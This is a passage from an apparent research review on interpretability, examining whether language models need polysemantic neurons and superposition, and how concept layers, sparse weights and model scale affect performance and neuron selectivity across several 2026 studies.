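The fits are also too uncertain to settle whether a small penalty remains. Each exponent was fitted to four points, and the models with and without concepts used different compute levels because the concept layer would have distorted the lowest one. The fitted floor drops by about 0.7 nats in both kinds of model when the layer is present, even though the layer can't make the text itself more predictable. The data evidently don't extend far enough to determine the floor, and its interval for the diffusion model with concepts is more than 2 nats wide.

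Not every shift is small. In autoregressive models, the exponent relating the best model size to compute rises from 0.528 for ordinary models to 0.621 for concept models. With a thousand times more compute, the best ordinary model would be 38 times larger and the best concept model 73 times larger.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model with a concept layer and eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its loss was 2.72. The Chinchilla-style fit to the small models had predicted 2.61, and a plain power law would have predicted 2.25. The small models were thus a reasonable guide to the loss of a much larger concept model. But this result does not show how much the concept layer increased the loss, because Madsen and colleagues did not train an ordinary diffusion model of the same size for comparison.

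The miss of 0.11 nats is not negligible either. Under the Chinchilla formula used earlier, shrinking an eight-billion-parameter model to about a quarter of its size would raise its loss by the same amount. This comparison is rough, because the formula describes autoregressive models and the loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound. The miss may also be unrelated to concepts. The full run used a different mixture of text, and its developers later concluded that they had masked too many tokens towards the end of the main training run.

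Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven tests, while six open models of similar size, which had used two to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. Steerling beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five it averaged 61.8 per cent, compared with 64.0 and 64.3 for those two models. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it can't isolate the layer's effect because the models differ in data, architecture and compute.

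In a smaller experiment that comes closer to a direct test, the researchers tried removing the uninterpreted residual, ε, from models with about one billion parameters, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The models lost so much capability that the researchers kept the residual. In the finished Steerling-8B, concepts account for 88 per cent of the total magnitude of the contributions to token scores, and the residual accounts for the rest. The 88 per cent includes the unnamed concepts, whose meanings people would still have to work out.

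Madsen and colleagues write that the concept layer sidesteps superposition "by construction", because each concept has its own learned vector. But the 33,000 named concepts share 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors must overlap. The typical overlap is at least 0.015. If 32 named concepts are active, the finished model's limit, and their signs are random, a simple readout of one would have an error of about 8 per cent of its signal. The unnamed concepts are much more crowded, because the developers confined them to 256 dimensions to save parameters. Their typical overlap is at least 0.06, and with up to 128 active, the error could reach about 70 per cent.

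With this layer, researchers don't have to find the directions, because they are parameters of the model. But the layer doesn't remove the superposition, and the neurons in the transformer layers below it remain ordinary. The study therefore measures the performance loss from attaching a readable list of concepts to a model, which may well be small, rather than the loss from making its neurons monosemantic.

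There is some evidence that interpretability itself improves with scale. In both kinds of model, larger training runs detected the named concepts better, separated them more cleanly from unnamed concepts, sent more of each prediction through the concepts, and gave concepts vectors that better matched their names. It is less clear how well these trends extend to eight billion parameters. At that size, the separation measure, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit against compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit that treated parameters and data separately, which had matched the small models better. The named and unnamed concepts also became entangled late in the full run, a problem that the small experiments had not revealed.

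### Do ordinary models become cleaner as they grow?

If more of the neurons in larger models were monosemantic without any constraint, enforcing monosemanticity might reduce performance less. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a trend in ordinary language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to five billion. They ran the same inputs through two separately trained models, correlated the activations of every pair of MLP neurons, and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match, which they call Rosetta neurons. A neuron that represents one common feature should recur in other models, but one that mixes several features probably won't, because the mix is likely to differ between models.

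The number of recurring neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many recurring ones, so the proportion that recur falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

The recurring neurons also became more selective in larger models. In the Pythia language models, their output weights were increasingly concentrated on a few tokens, while those of the other neurons were hardly concentrated at any size. In OpenCLIP, a family of vision models, an AI judge looked at the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly. As the models grew, it found a single coherent feature more often in recurring neurons and less often in the others.

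One recurring neuron was selective enough to be useful in practice. The researchers used it to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages, and it scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect selection. A non-recurring neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09.

These measures are proxies, as Dravid and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron can promote a few related tokens and still respond to several unrelated inputs, and the 20 images that activate it most strongly may not reveal its weaker meanings. The comparison between recurring and other neurons is more convincing than either trend alone because both groups are measured the same way.

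Their explanation resembles the capacity argument of Scherlis and colleagues. If the importance of features falls with rank *r* as *r*^−β, and a network has limited capacity for keeping features apart, the most important features get clean neurons, and their number grows as *N*^(1/β), where *N* is the number of neurons. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. As the network grows, features that already have clean neurons become cleaner, while a growing number of less important features stay mixed.

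This model gives a rough estimate of how much performance a network would lose if its features could not share neurons. If the network kept only its *N* most important features, the total importance of those it dropped would fall as *N*^−(β−1). With an exponent of 0.6, β is about 1.67, and doubling the number of neurons would cut the dropped importance by 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the example with α = 1.2. But β comes from fitting a theory to neuron counts rather than measuring what features contribute to the loss, so the comparison mainly shows how strongly any forecast depends on the least important features.

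### Why the answers differ

The studies restrict different things, so the performance loss can grow with model size in one and shrink in another without contradiction. The loss grows in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, which lose all their overlapping directions and have no spare width to compensate. The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues can spread out over more neurons. The loss shrinks for Madsen and colleagues, who leave the neurons alone and add a description at the end. Dravid and colleagues studied neurons under no restriction, so the growing selectivity they found shows what ordinary training does with extra capacity, but not how much performance would be lost by forcing the remaining neurons to become selective too.

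The unit used to measure the cost matters as much. Under the Chinchilla formula, a loss gap can shrink while the equivalent size stays the same, and in the toy model the two measures move in opposite directions. For example, we can apply the two rules for α = 1.2 to invented starting losses at a width of 1,000: 0.30 without sharing and 0.05 with it. The rules determine the losses at every other width.

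| Width | Loss without sharing | Loss with sharing | Difference | Extra width needed to match sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 7,800 times |
| 2,000 | 0.261 | 0.025 | 0.236 | 124,000 times |
| 4,000 | 0.227 | 0.013 | 0.215 | 2 million times |

The difference in loss shrinks with every doubling, while the extra width needed to remove it grows 16-fold. Even if training with sparse weights took the same 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at every size, a laboratory could spare that much compute for a small research model but not for its largest one.

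## Do efficient networks need polysemantic neurons?

The claim that efficient networks need polysemantic neurons can mean at least three things. Evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others, so it helps to pair each with the finding that would refute it.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Sharing helps at a fixed size: with a given number of neurons, a network performs better if features share them. | A monosemantic network of the same size that performs equally well, on rare knowledge as well as on average |
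| Sharing is unavoidable at any size: no monosemantic network performs as well, however wide it is. | A single monosemantic network, of any width, that does |
| Sharing exists because it pays: trained networks have polysemantic neurons because those neurons lower the loss. | Polysemantic neurons whose extra meanings researchers can remove without raising the loss |

The bounds on computing with shared neurons support the claim about fixed size, but only for networks that are short of neurons and whose features are rare. Toy networks with neurons to spare could be monosemantic without losing performance.

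The claim about networks of any size is hard to defend literally. A language model reads a limited number of tokens from a limited vocabulary, so a vast network could in principle have a separate neuron for every possible input. Nobody could build such a network, and studying its neurons would explain nothing. It is more useful to ask whether a monosemantic network of feasible size can perform as well as a polysemantic one. The Sparse Transformer, which matched a dense model after an eightfold increase in width, comes closest to an example, but it is small and some of its neurons may still have weak second meanings.

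### One neuron and four contexts

The best-known argument that monosemantic language models are unattainable comes from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues at first thought that changing the architecture could produce a model without superposition, though probably with a much higher loss. Such a model would have been valuable for research even if it was too weak for practical use. They tried several ways of making activations sparse, ending with models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition disappeared but the neurons stayed polysemantic, and the researchers abandoned the approach as "fundamentally non-viable".

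They explain the result with an example. Suppose a text is always in one of four equally likely contexts, A to D, and each context is always followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and learns one set of predictions for each state.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that context. The neuron is off in the other three and doesn't distinguish them, so the model gives each of their tokens a probability of one third and has a loss of ln 3. The average loss is 0.75 · ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two contexts remain possible in either state, and the loss is always ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Interference plays no part, because only one context occurs at a time.

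The advantage grows with the number of contexts. With 1,000 contexts, a neuron that is on for only one lowers the loss by 0.008 nats, because a neuron that is nearly always off gives the rest of the network very little information. A neuron that is on for half of the contexts lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, almost 90 times as much.

If the loss is instead squared error on the same predicted probabilities, both versions of the neuron have an error of exactly 0.50. Bricken and colleagues note that, more generally, squared error can leave the two solutions tied or even favour the monosemantic one. Their sparse autoencoders are trained with squared error and so should avoid the problem, but language models are trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in the example.

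The example does not establish their conclusion because it depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the loss would be zero and no neuron would need more than one meaning. Allowing only one active neuron creates an extreme version of this shortage, even in a wide layer. A layer of 8,192 neurons can then convey at most 13 bits about its input, whereas eight active neurons can convey about 89 bits by which ones they are. The failure of models with one active neuron is therefore weak evidence about designs that allow several at once, such as the Sparse Transformer.

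The contexts in the example also have nothing in common, while contexts in real text often have something in common. Suppose A and B lead to the same next token half the time, and each leads to its own token otherwise. C and D share a different token in the same way. It now matters which contexts the neuron covers.

| Neuron is on for | Loss, unrelated contexts | Loss, A related to B and C to D |
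|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| A and C | 0.69 | 1.39 |

A neuron that covers the related pair does best, and one that covers an unrelated pair does slightly worse than one that covers A alone. If A is Java code and B is JavaScript, the best neuron detects program code, which most people would call one feature. The loss function thus favors neurons that cover many contexts, but these are polysemantic only if the most useful grouping has no common meaning. Bricken and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens in language models when sparsity is extreme, but the example doesn't show that it has to happen.

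Some polysemantic neurons probably don't improve a network's performance. Weights are random when training begins, so a neuron may respond weakly to two unrelated features, and training can strengthen both responses. If each of 512 features were assigned at random to one of 1,024 neurons, about 39 per cent of the features would share a neuron with another, even though 61 per cent of the neurons would have no feature. Real training is less random than this, but Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, which also had two neurons per feature, became more or less polysemantic depending on their starting biases, with practically the same loss.

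### What neurons in ordinary models respond to

All three claims are based on the assumption that most neurons in ordinary networks are polysemantic. Early studies gave good reason to think so. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2013 that found the neurons of vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and work from 2020 in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. Several studies from 2026 dispute this assumption for newer models.

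*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata had earlier started the OpenAI project that could explain few of GPT-2's neurons, and attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

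On this account, much of the remaining untidiness comes from neurons whose responses spread to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The examples that activate it most strongly would look like an arbitrary mixture to anyone who had not watched it develop.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers found the most famous polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained version. The retrained version had the same size and training data, but used newer architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Neurons remained easy to interpret in versions across a 300-fold range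 of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

We would expect this behaviour from the table of related contexts. It also counts against the claim that polysemantic neurons exist because they benefit the network, at least in InceptionV1. The improvements help deep networks learn, so the cleaner neurons are unlikely to have reduced accuracy.

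The 90 per cent figure needs more caution. Cammarata calls the essay informal and the hypothesis a working one, and notes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Counting poles rather than whole neurons also makes a difference, because a neuron that signals one feature with positive values and an unrelated one with negative values has two clean poles but is polysemantic in the usual sense. Toy networks adopt this arrangement when two features share a dimension. The 90 per cent figure doesn't show how often the two poles of a real neuron signal unrelated features.

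### How much depends on weak activations?

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's performance suffers without its weak activations, where neurons' second meanings tend to appear. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 35 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

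They call the effect modest, but it looks larger when expressed as an equivalent reduction in model size. If the original loss is about 2 nats, the increase is 0.058 nats. By the Chinchilla formula, shrinking an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters to about 28 per cent of its size would raise its loss by the same amount, as would shrinking one with three billion parameters to about 53 per cent. These are rough figures for a different kind of model, and further training might reverse part of the increase. Still, weak activations evidently carry information that the model uses, though some of it may not consist of second meanings.

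Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier units drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. To test their descriptions of the neurons, they gave them to a judge model, which distinguished passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating the neurons from these descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching them off, but only where the neurons were strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

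Other researchers soon questioned how far the sparsity result generalises. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Both trends held in all four families of dense models.

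This complicates the hope that neurons become easier to study as models grow. A smaller share suggests more selective neurons, but explaining the prediction of a single token requires considering about twenty times as many of them. inneratom-ai included a shared expert that the original test of the Goodfire model had left untouched, and found that 12 per cent of the active neurons were necessary, rather than 7.8 per cent.

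The group also found that much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router. The neurons looked selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The group has not repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

A different objection concerns the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. This matters because a neuron could appear to have only one meaning in a sample of ordinary text, yet have a second meaning so rare that the sample hardly ever includes it.

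### What a neuron adds to the output

Most tests of monosemanticity are based on what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examine the neuron's effect. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They identified the concepts these vectors promote and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

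The finding suggests that features with unrelated effects rarely share a neuron, at least among effects strong enough to read. If they did, the neuron's fixed vector would have to contain both effects, so the neuron would add the unwanted one every time it fired for the other feature.

But the 1 per cent is not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds the token "John" in passages about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Because these inputs are unrelated but the output is the same, the neuron is polysemantic only when measured by what activates it, not by what it does.

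Such a neuron is useful because it groups contexts that call for the same next token, which is the most efficient grouping in the one-neuron example. Responding to the second kind of context improves prediction without causing interference, since both inputs need the same token. A training penalty that forced every neuron to respond to only one kind of input would break up such groupings and could raise the loss without removing any harmful overlap.

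In the second part of their paper, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are specific enough to be useful. They chose single neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The model was not trained to be interpretable, yet these neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

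### How many neurons does one task take?

To address this question, Arora and colleagues studied circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "have" than "has". They used 300 pairs of examples to estimate how much each neuron contributed to this difference. They then fixed all but the most important neurons at their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

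About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and fixing those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were about the same size, which is surprising if neurons mix features that autoencoders separate.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used an MLP layer's outputs, after the second weight matrix, rather than its neurons. Circuits made of outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues eliminated the rest of the autoencoders' advantage with a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, so neurons had looked worse partly because of the methods used to study them.

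In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the answer in the expected way. Weakening a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions.

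These results don't establish that the neurons are monosemantic. A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but each of them may do something else in other tasks. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer into a dense one, each sparse neuron's activity was spread over about 20 dense neurons, which also carried the activity of other sparse neurons. If Llama's features were spread as thinly, ten features would account for a circuit of 200 neurons. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example are also less than a tenth of those the method found, and the researchers chose them because they made sense.

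The age of the model may matter too. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers, in which each activation is the product of two values computed from the input, may let newer models hold more features without losing sparsity. If so, clean neurons in Llama and Qwen don't contradict older reports of messy ones in GPT-2. Developers would have reduced polysemanticity by accident while looking for better performance, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that reducing it must greatly hurt performance.

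### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if these studies are right and most neurons in modern models have one main function, superposition could still be essential to the models, because monosemantic neurons, like those of the Sparse Transformer, still have to share the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons of each MLP layer write into only 4,096 dimensions.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model near full capacity should compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in its neurons. Superposition in both places would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components. It finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than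 there are neurons, although the count depends on what the method can detect.

The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues show that monosemantic neurons can read from a compressed input when few features are active at once. A language model's residual stream carries many more at once. The largest Gemma 3 model needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, and its stream has 5,376 dimensions. If all of those neurons were equally strong and wrote in random directions, the interference in reading any one of them would be about 93 per cent of the signal. The model works better than that would allow, so most activations are presumably much weaker than the strongest, and many neurons probably write similar things.

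Monosemantic neurons would also not make the whole network easy to interpret. A researcher can measure how one neuron affects another in a later layer by taking the dot product of the vector the first adds to the residual stream and the weights the second uses to read it. When the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, this product is almost never zero, even for unrelated neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. It points out that even a perfect set of features would leave the connections between them in superposition, because every feature still has to pass through the narrow stream.

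Monosemantic neurons are compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and in a wide enough layer they make it unavoidable. Evidence about neurons is therefore of little use for estimating how much performance a model would lose if superposition were removed everywhere. Making a model's neurons monosemantic might barely reduce its performance if most of them nearly are already, but giving every feature its own dimension in the stream could still reduce it severely.

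### Is there always one more useful concept?

The sceptics in the debate over SoLU had a more general argument that networks need polysemantic neurons. If a network can always gain by dividing concepts more finely, from birds to finches to single species, then a network of any size could use more features than it has neurons, and some neurons will have to represent several.

Bricken and colleagues provide some support for the premise. They extracted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features from a single layer of 512 neurons and found no natural limit to the number of features. Features in a small dictionary tended to split into several finer ones in a larger dictionary, but the finer features were mostly variations on the coarser ones.

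The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, because a network that runs out of neurons can instead leave out the least useful features. For example, knowing a fact that is relevant to one token in a million might raise the probability of the correct token from 0.6 per cent to 90 per cent. That would reduce the loss by about 5 nats on that token but by only 0.000005 nats on average, which is too little for any measurement of the loss to detect.

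The reply holds for any single fact but not for all of them together. Dropping 10,000 such facts would raise the loss by 0.05 nats, about as much as making a model with one billion parameters 30 per cent smaller. Whether a monosemantic network can drop its rarest features without performing much worse therefore depends on how quickly their combined value declines, which nobody has measured in a language model.

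Having features this rare share neurons should still work better than dropping them, but the gain may be too small for training to find. A feature that lowers the loss by 0.000005 nats produces only a small gradient, which weight decay or random variation between batches of text can outweigh. Ordinary networks probably drop many rare features too, in which case a monosemantic network would be at less of a disadvantage.

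Neurons can also become coarser, as they did in Cammarata's smaller image models, and a combination of coarse neurons can still identify something specific. Suppose one neuron represents composers, another the eighteenth century and a third Salzburg, and each adds one point to every name that fits. Mozart gets three points and most other names get two or fewer. Twenty yes-or-no neurons can distinguish about a million combinations, so a network can encode many more facts than it has neurons, although its weights still have to store the information.

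Shone and Dunlap found something similar in a real model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. Linsefors also doubts that a network needs superposition to store more facts than it has neurons.

Whether this counts as sharing depends on what one calls a feature. If every fact is a feature, the layer holds more features than it has dimensions, the patterns for Mozart and Haydn overlap, and the composer neuron is used for thousands of facts. If only the properties are features, each has its own neuron and nothing is in superposition. Either way, a person can state the composer neuron's meaning in one word, unlike that of a neuron that responds to both composers and car parts because the two rarely appear together. The argument from unlimited concepts shows that a finite network must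 reuse its neurons, but not that the things sharing a neuron should be unrelated.
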